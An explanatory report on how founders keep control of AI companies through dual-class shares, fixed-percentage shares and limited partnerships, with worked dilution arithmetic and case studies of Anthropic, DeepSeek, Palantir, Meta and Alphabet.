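# Dual-class shares and limited partnerships in AI companies: founder control, valuation and oversight

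## Shares, votes and boards: who controls a company

Dual-class shares and limited partnerships are legal devices that let a company take investors' money while a founder or other small group keeps control. A company with dual-class shares issues two kinds of share, one with more votes than the other. In a limited partnership, investors put their money into a separate vehicle, and whoever manages the vehicle votes the shares it holds. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, use both. DeepSeek in China has used limited partnerships, Meta and Alphabet have shares with unequal votes, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a trust choose most of its directors. All of these depart from the ordinary way of controlling a company.

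In the United States, that arrangement comes largely from Delaware law, because many large companies, including Anthropic, incorporate there. Every other state has an equivalent of Delaware's central rule that a board of directors runs the company, according to Open Casebook, a collection of online law textbooks.

### The chain of control

A shareholder owns part of a company but has no right to run it. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting, under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211* describes that election as the point where shareholders have their biggest say. The board ordinarily appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The chief executive and staff then make the decisions that outsiders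 care about in an AI company: which model to train next, how long to test it, and whether to release it.

Suppose a shareholder with 90% of the votes thinks a new model is too dangerous to release. The shareholder cannot order the company to hold it back, but can replace the directors, and the new directors can give the order or find a chief executive who will. In most companies, shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove a director without giving a reason. Often replacing directors is unnecessary, because a chief executive who knows that one person can replace the whole board has good reason to listen to that person.

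Unless a company has adopted another rule, the candidates for director with the most votes win the seats, so a shareholder with a majority of the votes can fill the whole board. If one shareholder has 51% of the votes for a seven-seat board and all the others back a rival list, each of the majority shareholder's seven candidates gets 51% and each rival gets 49%. The majority shareholder fills all seven seats, and the other shareholders elect nobody.

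A company can change this in its charter, the founding document that it files with the state (formally, the certificate of incorporation). Three options matter for what follows:

- Cumulative voting, where shareholders may pile all their votes onto a few candidates. In the example above, the 49% could then secure three of the seven seats.
- A staggered board, whose directors stand for election in different years. A newcomer who buys a majority of the votes may have to wait through two annual elections to get a majority of the seats, because shareholders in such a company can by default remove directors only for cause.
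- Seats that belong to one class of share. Only the holders of that class elect those directors, and only they can remove them without cause. A holder with very little money in the company, or none, can control the board this way.

Once in office, directors have a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of someone who manages other people's property to act in those people's interests. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own explanation of its company law, divides this into a duty of loyalty and a duty of care, both owed to the company and its shareholders. Roughly, directors must not enrich themselves at the company's expense, and they must inform themselves before they decide. Judges mostly defer to directors who have met both duties. A shareholder who merely thinks a decision foolish therefore has little basis for a lawsuit, which is one reason the votes matter so much.

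Several AI companies have changed their directors' duty by becoming public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of these for-profit companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

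Directors of a public benefit corporation meet their duty to balance profit against other interests if they are informed, have no conflicting interest, and avoid a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is very easy to meet. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The status is best read as permission, since it gives directors who give up some profit for safety firmer legal ground. It doesn't change who controls the company, because whoever could elect the board before can still elect it.

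### Votes and money

A share normally carries both voting rights and economic rights. Voting rights let the holder vote on directors and other matters that the company puts to its shareholders. Economic rights entitle the holder to part of the profits, the dividends and the proceeds if someone buys the company. Delaware's default is one vote per share, so a holder with 20% of the shares has 20% of the votes and 20% of the economic rights.

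One vote per share is only a default. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, a company may create classes of share with full votes, limited votes or no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes two very different classes. One consists of a single founders' share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no economic rights. The other, held mainly by business partners, has full economic rights and almost no votes.

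The control gap, which the finance literature calls the wedge, is the difference between a holder's share of the votes and its share of the economic rights. Someone with 10% of the economic rights and 55% of the votes has a control gap of 45 percentage points. It helps to distinguish ownership from control because a "20% stake" gives some indication of who gets the money but may come with 20% of the votes or none.

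The two basic types of stock are common and preferred. Holders of common stock divide whatever remains after everyone with a prior claim has been paid. Holders of preferred stock are paid before them, whether from dividends, the proceeds of a sale, or both. In Open Casebook's sample clause for a start-up, preferred holders receive $5 a share in a sale or merger before common holders receive anything. This preference concerns money, and the company's charter determines whether preferred stock also has votes, and how many.

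Stock exchanges call a listed company a "controlled company" when one holder or group has more than half of the voting power. Anthropic is a controlled company. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent, as Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* explains.

Delaware has its own, broader test for a "controlling stockholder". A holder with as little as one third of the votes can qualify if they also have authority over the management, and the votes and authority together give them as much power as a majority holder. A founder who is also chief executive is the obvious example.

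### How new money dilutes a founder

When a company raises money by issuing new shares, existing shareholders who do not buy any face dilution, meaning they own a smaller percentage of the company even though they have sold nothing.

Suppose a company has 10,000 shares with one vote each, and the founder holds 6,000. The company then raises money three times, and each time the new investors receive 20% of the enlarged company. To do this, the company issues one new share for every four that already exist.

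| | Total shares | Founder's shares | Founder's share of the votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| After the first round | 12,500 | 6,000 | 48% |
| After the second round | 15,625 | 6,000 | 38.4% |
| After the third round | 19,531 | 6,000 | 30.7% |

Each round multiplies the founder's percentage by 0.8, so after three rounds the founder has 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 30.7%. The founder loses the majority in the first round, falling to 48%, and by the third is also below the one-third threshold in Delaware's test for a controlling stockholder.

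The founder may have done extremely well financially. If the company was worth $100 million at the start and $10 billion at the end, the founder's holding went from $60 million to about $3 billion. The only problem is the loss of voting power, which the special structures solve by letting the founder keep selling economic rights without selling control.

How weak is a founder with 30.7%? It depends on the other shareholders. Many small holders never vote, and what counts in an election is the votes of those who take part. If holders of only 60% of the shares do so, the founder included, then the founder has just over half of the votes present and can still choose the whole board. But this is a bad thing to rely on. The other holders are most likely to turn up and combine when they disagree with the founder about something large, for example when the founder wants to delay a profitable model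 for more safety testing. (Or the reverse, when the founder wants to rush a model out and the investors are nervous.)

### Why AI companies meet the problem in a sharp form

No law forces a founder to give up control by issuing new shares. The board decides whether to issue them, and a founder who controls the board can refuse. A company with modest costs can stop raising money while the founder still has a majority.

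A frontier developer finds it much harder to stop selling shares because of what computing costs. Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which took the figure from an amended filing of November 10, 2026. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company has committed itself for years, while its customers can leave at any time. If revenue falls short, selling shares is one of the main ways to raise the money.

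Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, the most of any in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is only slightly more than one year of the obligations above.

Two facts count against this. First, Anthropic was not short of cash when it went public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, though he also expects the company to need more computing than it has already ordered. Second, a high share price lets a company raise money while giving up fewer votes. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company sold 980 million shares in the offering and had a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. At that day's closing price of $97.17, this implies about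 18 billion shares in all, so the largest share sale ever amounted to only some 5% of the company. The three rounds of 20% in the example would dilute existing shareholders much more.

So a founder's control is at greater risk in the early funding rounds, when the share price is low and each dollar buys a larger stake, than in the late rounds of a very successful company. But the price may not stay high. If a developer needs to raise tens of billions of dollars after its shares have fallen by three quarters, it must issue four times as many shares to raise the same amount. Founders who want to be sure of keeping control therefore have reason to arrange it in advance, while investors are still eager enough to accept the terms.

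### Three questions to ask of any structure

The arrangements at different AI companies look very unlike one another, but the same three questions get to the bottom of most of them.

Control of a board depends on how many directors each holder can elect. A holder with most of the general voting power may still choose only a minority of the directors if the charter lets someone else fill the other seats.

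Special rights last only as long as the charter provisions that create them. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board generally has to propose an amendment, and a majority of the voting stock must then approve it. Ordinary shareholders cannot begin the process on their own, and a founder with most of the votes can block it. If an amendment would harm the rights of one class of shares in particular, that class gets a separate vote, even if its shares otherwise have no votes. A company can also require more than a simple majority for certain decisions, and removing that requirement then takes the same larger majority. Some charters authorize the board to create new kinds of stock by itself, which can shift the balance of votes without a shareholder vote.

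A founder who owns 60% of an ordinary company loses 60 cents of every dollar that a bad decision costs the shareholders, and so has a strong reason to be careful with their money. That reason weakens as the control gap widens. A share with votes and no economic rights exposes its holder to no financial loss, although the holder may well own other shares that do. For example, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares. Having nothing at stake can also be an advantage, since a trustee who earns nothing from a release has no financial reason to hurry it.

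Some of the possible losses from frontier AI would fall on people who never invested in the company. A shareholder can ordinarily lose no more than the price of the shares, but a model that helps someone carry out an attack, or that its developer cannot contain, could do far more damage than that to outsiders. The directors of a public benefit corporation must take those outsiders' interests into account, but the outsiders cannot vote for the board or sue over how it weighs their interests against others.

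## Limited partnerships: investing without a vote

With a limited partnership, a founder can keep the votes without creating any special class of share, because the partnership buys ordinary shares and the founder manages it. DeepSeek raised most of its outside money this way in 2026. (OpenAI also used a limited partnership when it took in investors in 2019, though a nonprofit controlled that one.)

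### What each partner decides and risks

A limited partnership has at least one general partner and at least one limited partner. The general partner runs the partnership, signs its contracts, votes any shares the partnership owns, and has unlimited liability for its debts. The limited partners supply most of the money and receive the share of profits and sale proceeds set by the partnership agreement. They can lose no more than they agreed to put in, and in exchange they stay out of management.

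Unlimited liability is often a weak reason for a general partner to be careful. The general partner is usually a limited-liability company, so its owner risks only what that company has. And a partnership that only holds shares and borrows nothing has hardly any debts to be liable for.

Under China's Partnership Enterprise Law, which applies to DeepSeek's partnerships, limited partners can read the audited accounts, inspect the books where their own interests are at stake, and make suggestions. They can also sue a partner who harms their interests, and they can sue on the partnership's behalf if the managing partner neglects to enforce its rights. Expelling a general partner is harder because, by default, all the other partners must agree and they need a cause such as gross negligence or misconduct in running the partnership.

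In Delaware, limited partners have similar rights to see information and to sue, but the partnership agreement can remove the general partner's fiduciary duties and leave little more than a duty to perform the contract in good faith. Limited partners' protection therefore depends largely on the agreement. Investors with bargaining power might obtain, for example, a right for three quarters of them to replace the general partner without giving a reason, while those competing to get in accept the terms the general partner offers.

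### Non-voting shares and special-purpose vehicles

A buyer of non-voting shares becomes a shareholder in the company, with a direct claim on its dividends and a shareholder's standing in court. A limited partner instead owns part of a partnership, and only the partnership is a shareholder in the company.

The two also have different effects on everyone else's votes. Nobody votes a non-voting share. Ordinary shares in a partnership keep their votes, and the general partner casts them. Suppose a founder owns 30 of a company's 100 shares, and the company issues 50 more to investors:

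| How the investors buy the 50 new shares | Founder's economic rights | Founder's votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary shares, bought directly | 20% | 20% |
| Non-voting shares | 20% | 30% |
| Ordinary shares, through a partnership that the founder manages | 20% | 53.3% |

The founder gives up the same economic rights in each case. Selling stock normally dilutes a founder's control, but non-voting shares leave the founder's voting power unchanged, and the partnership raises it to a majority because the founder now votes 80 of the 150 shares.

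A partnership like this is often also a special-purpose vehicle, an entity that exists to do one thing, such as pooling several investors' money to buy shares in one start-up. A special-purpose vehicle may be a limited partnership, a company or another legal form, and its manager may be the founder or someone else. Who manages it matters most for control. A venture capital firm that pools its clients' money in a special-purpose vehicle can vote the shares against the founder, which won't happen if the founder is the manager.

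### DeepSeek's first outside round

DeepSeek started in 2023 inside High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and High-Flyer's profits funded it for about three years. In June 2026 it closed its first outside round, of more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang, the chief executive, put in 20 billion yuan, according to 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*. The internet company Tencent put in 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital 3 billion each.

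These outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes in DeepSeek and may not sell for five years. As is common in venture capital, they get financial information that outsiders lack and priority if DeepSeek raises money again. The lock-up is unusual, since investors actively trade shares in private companies such as ByteDance and OpenAI. 机器之心 reported that it was meant to deter anyone who wanted a quick exit. Liang's team also demanded the identity of every limited partner in the investing funds, so that no stake would end up with strangers.

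Tencent's 10 billion yuan shows how the chain works:

1. Tencent pays the money into Hangzhou Chengli, the June partnership, and becomes a limited partner.
2. Hangzhou Chengli buys new shares in DeepSeek. The company register of July 14 gave it 8.52% of DeepSeek, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). Tencent's part of that comes to a little under 3% of DeepSeek.
3. Hangzhou Chengce, a small consulting company, is the general partner of Hangzhou Chengli and votes the whole 8.52%.
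4. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, reported.

If DeepSeek pays a dividend, the money travels back along the chain to Tencent. The votes go to Hangzhou Chengce and stay there.

Some investors are even further removed from DeepSeek. By-Health, a listed maker of food supplements, indirectly holds 0.04% of the company through a fund that invested in Hangzhou Chengli. One general partner sits between By-Health and Hangzhou Chengli, and Liang's general partner sits between Hangzhou Chengli and DeepSeek.

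The terms of the June round come from The Information, which relied on two unnamed people, according to 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*. In July, 虎嗅's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026) cautioned that DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms and that outlets disagreed about amounts and stakes. The register lists the partnership as the shareholder and the investors only as partners, which supports the main point. It does not mention the lock-up, the access to financial information or the priority in later rounds, so those terms still rest on the unnamed sources.

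The valuation has better support. Chinese listed companies that invested indirectly had to disclose what they bought, and 证券时报 calculated from two of these disclosures that DeepSeek was worth 320 to 350 billion yuan after the round. This fits the unnamed sources' figure of "above $50 billion" (about 338 billion yuan). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) gives a figure of about 400 billion yuan from another unnamed source, which fits less well.

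Liang's 20 billion yuan is harder to trace in the register. At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, the 51 billion that Chinese media report for the round should have bought about 14.6% of DeepSeek. But the new shareholders received only 8.8%, which is what 31 billion buys, and Liang's own direct holding didn't grow in July. Perhaps he was paying for shares he had received in April, when DeepSeek raised its registered capital by half and his direct stake went from 1% to 34%. The register doesn't record what anyone paid, so this is a guess.

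### The exception, and the claim that Liang has every vote

One investor, the state-owned National AI Industry Investment Fund, got different terms. It put about 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek and received votes and no lock-up. In July the fund appeared on the register as a shareholder in its own right, with 0.28%, which confirms that it invested directly. Because 0.28% cannot swing any vote, what the fund can do with its stake depends partly on its influence outside the shareholders' meeting.

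Even so, the state fund's votes contradict another widely repeated figure. 虎嗅 gives Liang 84.29% of the economic rights and 100% of the votes, but in the same passage says the state fund has votes too. The likely explanation is that both of Liang's figures describe DeepSeek before anybody else bought in, since DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* ties them to the capital increase he made before the round.

If so, the July share issue reduced Liang's economic rights to about 77%, assuming he acquired nothing else. His share of the votes fell only to 99.7%.

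### The October round

DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October 2026. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* that the company increased its target twice, and 刘 puts the final amount at 105.5 billion yuan, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek had not commented on the amount, so these numbers too come from media reports.

In this case the register allows a fairly good check of the reported total of 105.5 billion yuan. Tencent reportedly put in 10 billion yuan, and it holds 9.5653% of Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that DeepSeek created for this round. If every partner paid the same price, the partnership took in about 104.5 billion yuan. The state fund again bought shares directly, which at the same price would have cost about 1 billion, and the sum matches the reported total. However, the partners' registered contributions add up to only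 3.44 billion yuan, so the register cannot show how much money has actually arrived.

The central term of the June round carried over to October. According to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, the October investors also entered a partnership and have no votes, and Hangzhou Chengce is again the general partner. DeepSeek seems to have honored its promise of priority, since a person close to the deal told 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, that investors from the June round had first call on places in October. It is less clear how much information the investors get. 杨 reports that participants received little material about DeepSeek, which seems inconsistent with the privileged access promised in June, though that promise was to people who had already invested.

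It is unclear whether the October investors also accepted a five-year lock-up. 郑, 刘 and 杨 all describe the new partnership in detail, but none of them mentions one. The answer could soon matter, because DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027. The June investors' lock-up runs until 2031, so unless the listing changes their terms, they could not sell their shares for four years after it.

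DeepSeek continued to vet investors and may have become stricter. 杨 reports that several funds wanted one prospective investor as a limited partner, but DeepSeek turned the investor down after seeing the list of names. Some industrial companies had to invest in DeepSeek through an investment firm's fund. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told that the terms were not negotiable.

The state fund remained the only exception. About 27% of the October money came from state-owned capital, according to 刘. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom joined the partnership like everyone else. At least one state investor had a rule against entering such structures and stayed out of the round.

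After the round, DeepSeek had five shareholders. The stakes below are those of November 17, from 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026):

| Shareholder | Stake in DeepSeek | Who votes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership older than the outside money | 49.70% | Liang, apparently |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, the October partnership | 17.27% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
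| Hangzhou Chengli, the June partnership | 7.04% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The fund |

Liang's control of Ningbo Cheng'en is inferred, but without that control he could never have had all the votes. Under China's Company Law, shareholders of a company like DeepSeek vote in proportion to their capital unless its articles provide otherwise. By that default, Liang now has 99.6% of the votes.

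His economic rights are much smaller. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts them at 67.42%, including his indirect holdings. Diluting the older figure of 84.29% through both rounds gives 63.5%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The control gap is therefore between 32 and 36 percentage points.

Tencent has put about 20 billion yuan into the two rounds and has an economic interest of about 4%, but no votes. The state fund has put in about a tenth as much and votes its 0.39% stake.

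### How little money the general partner needs

Before the October investors joined, Hangzhou Chengyan had total registered contributions of 6,000 yuan. Its general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, accounted for 5,000 yuan (about $750), or 83.33%. When 31 investors came in, Chengce's share dropped to 0.0001%, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). Chengce still votes all the shares the partnership holds because it remained the general partner.

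At the October valuation of 615.5 billion yuan:

- The partnership's 17.265% of DeepSeek is worth about 106 billion yuan.
- The general partner's 0.0001% of the partnership is worth about 106,000 yuan, or $16,000. (The register rounds to four decimal places, so the true amount could be half as much again.)
- Each yuan that the general partner has at stake therefore votes about a million yuan of DeepSeek shares.

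The same arithmetic applies to a block of any size. If the partnership owned 51% of DeepSeek, its general partner could control the company with a stake worth a few hundred thousand yuan. The general partner would then lose almost nothing from a decision that ruined the limited partners.

Liang, by contrast, has most of the economic rights in DeepSeek through his other holdings. If DeepSeek's value fell by half, he would lose far more than all the outside investors together. This gives them a reason to trust him with their votes, at least where money is concerned. It protects them less if he cares about something else more than money, as he may.

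### What if the founder changes course?

DeepSeek already publishes its models' trained weights for anyone to download for free and run, and investors knew this when they bought in. According to one of Jiang's sources, Liang told them in an online meeting in May that DeepSeek was only interested in making AI models more intelligent, so they would have little basis for complaining later that he had hidden his priorities.

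But suppose he goes much further and stops charging for anything, or drops language models and turns DeepSeek into a different kind of business. If Tencent and the other limited partners think this will destroy their investment, they can try several things.

The limited partners cannot outvote Liang because they have no votes. They might get some by removing the general partner, but under the default rule they would have to agree unanimously and show misconduct or something similarly serious. Even if they managed this in both partnerships and the state fund joined them, they would together have 24.7% of the votes, against 75.3% for Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en. Amending the articles of a Chinese company takes two thirds of the votes, so Liang could still do it and the investors could not block him.

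Liang would therefore have won the votes in 2026 even without the partnerships. The partnerships keep thirty-odd investors out of the shareholders' meeting and deny them a shareholder's rights to information and to sue. They also protect his control in future rounds, when selling ordinary shares directly might take him below two thirds of the votes and eventually below half.

A lawsuit is possible but unpromising. The limited partners' contract is with the general partner and concerns the partnership, whose purpose is still to hold DeepSeek shares. To challenge what DeepSeek itself did, the limited partners have to persuade a court that the partnership had a claim as a shareholder and that the general partner wrongly failed to bring it, and then win that claim.

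Investors would have a decent case if Liang had enriched himself, for example by selling DeepSeek's best technology cheaply to another company of his. Giving models away to everyone is different, because he gains nothing at the investors' expense. He also has a business argument for it. 虎嗅 reports him saying that DeepSeek sets its prices to earn back its hardware costs in ten months, and that on those terms open models don't hurt the business at all. A court would find it hard to call that deliberate harm, even if he turned out to be mistaken. Winning a lawsuit also cannot get the weights back once they are public. An investor who objected to a release because the model was dangerous would be in the same position, with an even weaker financial claim.

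The partnership agreements seem unlikely to give investors more than these defaults, since so many investors heard in October that the terms were not negotiable.

A shareholder who has lost confidence would normally sell, but the lock-up prevents the June investors from doing so until 2031. The lock-up matters as much as the missing votes, because investors who can sell can put some pressure on a founder by lowering the price.

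The limited partners' best remaining leverage is to refuse new money. They had very little leverage in October, when so many investors wanted to get in that DeepSeek doubled its target. They would have more in a bad year, if DeepSeek had large computing bills and few other buyers for its shares. A stock market listing would give DeepSeek another source of money without requiring Liang to give up control. As 虎嗅 points out, the STAR Market lets companies list with unequal voting rights, so he could sell shares to the public and keep a majority of the votes through shares that carry extra votes.

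## Multi-class shares: more votes for founders

If DeepSeek lists on the STAR Market with shares that carry extra votes, it will join many American technology companies that already do this. In a company with multi-class shares, investors own their shares directly rather than through a partnership, but the charter gives each of their shares fewer votes than a founder's share, or none at all.

There are three main designs:

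- Super-voting shares have more votes than ordinary shares, usually ten each. The founder keeps these, and the company sells ordinary shares to everyone else.
- Non-voting shares leave the division of votes unchanged, however many of them the company issues.
- A fixed-percentage share has a set proportion of all the votes. Its votes increase automatically when the company issues other shares, and its holder may own little else.

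Companies often combine these. Alphabet has super-voting and non-voting shares, and Anthropic has non-voting shares and a fixed-percentage share for its founders.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counts how many newly listed companies have more than one class of stock. According to Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg reports, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 did. So did 41% of all companies that listed that year, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. With only 31 technology listings, the proportion could easily be quite different in another year. Still, Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic all have several classes. (Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, have one vote per share.)

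### How small a stake is enough

Suppose a founder owns a fraction e of a company, all of it in super-voting shares with k votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share. For every ke votes the founder has, the others have 1 − e. So:

founder's share of the votes = ke / (ke + 1 − e)

A founder with 20% of the company and ten votes per share has 2 / (2 + 0.8), or 71.4% of the votes.

If a founder owns a fraction e of a company's shares, each with k votes, and all other shares have one vote, the founder has a majority when ke > 1 − e, or e > 1/(k + 1). The founder therefore needs more than about 9.1% of the shares with ten votes per share, or 4.8% with twenty.

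Super-voting shares slow the dilution of a founder's voting power but do not stop it, because every new ordinary share gives another shareholder a vote while the founder's number of votes stays the same. The table below uses the earlier example of a founder who starts with 60% of a company and sells new investors 20% of the enlarged company in each funding round. With one vote per share, this founder lost the majority in the first round.

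| | Founder's economic rights | Votes with ten per founder share | Votes if new shares are non-voting | Votes with a fixed-percentage share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 60% | 93.8% | 60% | 60% |
| After three rounds | 30.7% | 81.6% | 60% | 50% |
| After eight rounds | 10.1% | 52.8% | 60% | 50% |
| After nine rounds | 8.1% | 46.7% | 60% | 50% |

With ten votes per share, the founder keeps the majority until the ninth round. The last column assumes a share like Palantir's, which adds votes only when the founder would otherwise have less than half.

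Founders lose control much faster by selling their own shares than by letting the company issue new ones. Super-voting shares normally turn into ordinary shares when the founder sells them, so that nobody can buy the extra votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each, every share sold takes ten votes from the founder and gives one to somebody else, which cuts the founder's lead by eleven votes. A new ordinary share issued to somebody else cuts it by only one.

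### Palantir's fixed-percentage share

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, has the best-known fixed-percentage design. Its three founders, Alexander Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, have Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which carry ten. They also control a special Class F. According to Palantir's *Description of Capital Stock*, the number of votes per Class F share varies to bring the founders' total to 49.999999% of the vote on each matter.

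Class F therefore has almost as many votes as all the outside shareholders together, minus the votes the founders already have from their other shares. If outsiders have 2,000 votes and the founders' other shares have 600, Class F has about 1,400. If Palantir then issues 500 ordinary shares to new investors, Class F goes up to about 1,900. If the founders instead sell 100 Class A shares, outsiders have 2,100 votes and the founders' other shares have 500, so Class F goes up to about 1,600. In both cases, the founders keep the same percentage of the votes.

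The founders' 49.999999% of the votes is just short of a majority, but outside shareholders would have to vote almost unanimously to defeat them. The main exception is a merger or sale that transfers control of Palantir. Such a deal needs 55% of all votes, so the founders would need about a tenth of the outside vote to approve it.

A trustee holds the Class F shares and votes them as at least two of the three founders instruct. If no two agree, the trustee votes against the proposal or, in an election of directors, withholds the votes. Thiel has kept some shares out of the arrangement and can vote those as he likes.

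The founders keep this power only while they and their affiliates together own at least 100 million shares, counting some rights to shares. Palantir's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports about 2.4 billion shares outstanding in April 2026, so the founders need to own about 4.2% of the company. If they had only ten-vote shares, they would need more than twice that percentage for a majority of votes. The threshold is a fixed number of shares, so it becomes a smaller percentage of the company every time Palantir issues stock.

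### Meta

Meta is a fairly pure case of super-voting shares, at least until January 2027. As of April 24, 2026, it had 2,196 million Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class B made up 13.5% of the shares and 60.9% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, holds nearly all the Class B shares. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, gives his stake as 60.6% of the votes and about 13.4% of the company, a control gap of 47 percentage points.

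Zuckerberg's share of the votes has risen since 2013, when it was 53.7%, even though Meta kept giving stock to its employees. Meta bought back and retired Class A shares, which has the opposite effect to the one in the table above. It spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 but has since stopped, and it now wants that cash for computing. Meanwhile, it granted employees $21 billion of stock in the first nine months of 2026.

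By then Meta also expected to need outside money. Management told the board in May that the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). Zuckerberg told a committee of independent directors that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. The committee met 33 times over eight months, and at one point its members discussed resigning. They eventually recommended a new class of non-voting shares, Class C.

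According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice of this decision to shareholders, companies belonging to Zuckerberg approved the change in writing on October 20. Together they held 56.1% of the votes, so the law required no approval from the other shareholders, and Meta held no meeting. When the new charter takes effect on January 19, 2027, every holder of a Class A or Class B share will receive one Class C share. This wide distribution is meant to create an active market in Class C before Meta sells more of it.

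Zuckerberg apparently did not yet need Class C to keep his majority of the votes. Gerut reports from the filing that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by issuing voting shares before he fell to half the votes. This fits the formula, which gives about 1.2 billion new Class A shares at roughly $590 each. He would then own 9.1% of the company.

Meta's first big sale is much smaller than that. On October 26 it announced plans to raise up to $95 billion, including about $60 billion from Class C shares, as Hoffman (2026) reports in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*. It began with the other $35 billion, in common stock and in preferred stock that converts into common stock, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta to raise up to $95 billion in equity* (2026).

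At about $590 a share, the effect on Zuckerberg's votes is:

| How Meta raises the $95 billion | Zuckerberg's votes afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| $60 billion in Class C, and $35 billion that all ends up as Class A | About 60.0% |
| All of it in Class A | About 58.9% |

So Class C saves him about one percentage point of the vote in this sale, and he would have kept his majority without it. It matters more for later sales, especially if Meta's share price falls. At half the price, the limit would drop from $700 billion to $350 billion, and a sale of "hundreds of billions" could well exceed that. Apart from votes, the directors also wanted to move quickly to raise money "before competitors saturate various funding options".

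Class C shares also help Zuckerberg personally, because they carry no votes and he can give them away or sell them without reducing his voting power. He has promised stock to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, his philanthropic organization, and he wanted to be ready to pay a proposed California wealth tax that could cost him billions. He would lose his majority if he sold just under a third of his super-voting shares, because each one sold cuts his lead by eleven votes.

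Under his agreement with Meta, Zuckerberg can sell 20% of his Class C shares at once, but he can sell the other 80% only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares. If Class A and Class C trade at about the same price, that 20% is a tenth of his total holding, or about $20 billion at the price above. Selling it would reduce his economic rights from 13.4% to about 12.1% and leave his votes unchanged. Meta may later pay further dividends in Class C shares if its share price reaches very high targets.

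Union pension funds and other shareholders are suing in Delaware to stop the plan, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. They say in their complaint that "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). Meta, then called Facebook, proposed a similar class of shares in 2016 that would have let Zuckerberg give away stock while keeping his votes (Fortune, 2016). It dropped the proposal in 2017 after a shareholder lawsuit.

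### Alphabet

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has had non-voting shares for more than a decade. It has about 5.8 billion Class A shares with one vote each, 836 million Class B shares with ten votes each and, according to its *Form 10-K*, 5.438 billion non-voting Class C shares. Only holders of Class A and Class B shares could vote at the company's annual meeting in June, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

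Class B makes up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares but has 58.9% of the votes, partly because almost half of the other shares have no vote. If every other share had one vote, Class B would have 42.6% of the votes, short of a majority.

Each further sale of non-voting stock lowers the share of the company a founder needs for a majority of votes. If a fraction n of the company's shares is non-voting and the founder holds only super-voting shares, the founder needs more than (1 − n)/(k + 1) of the company. At Alphabet, n is 45%, so Class B holders would keep their majority as long as they owned more than about 5% of the company, instead of 9.1%.

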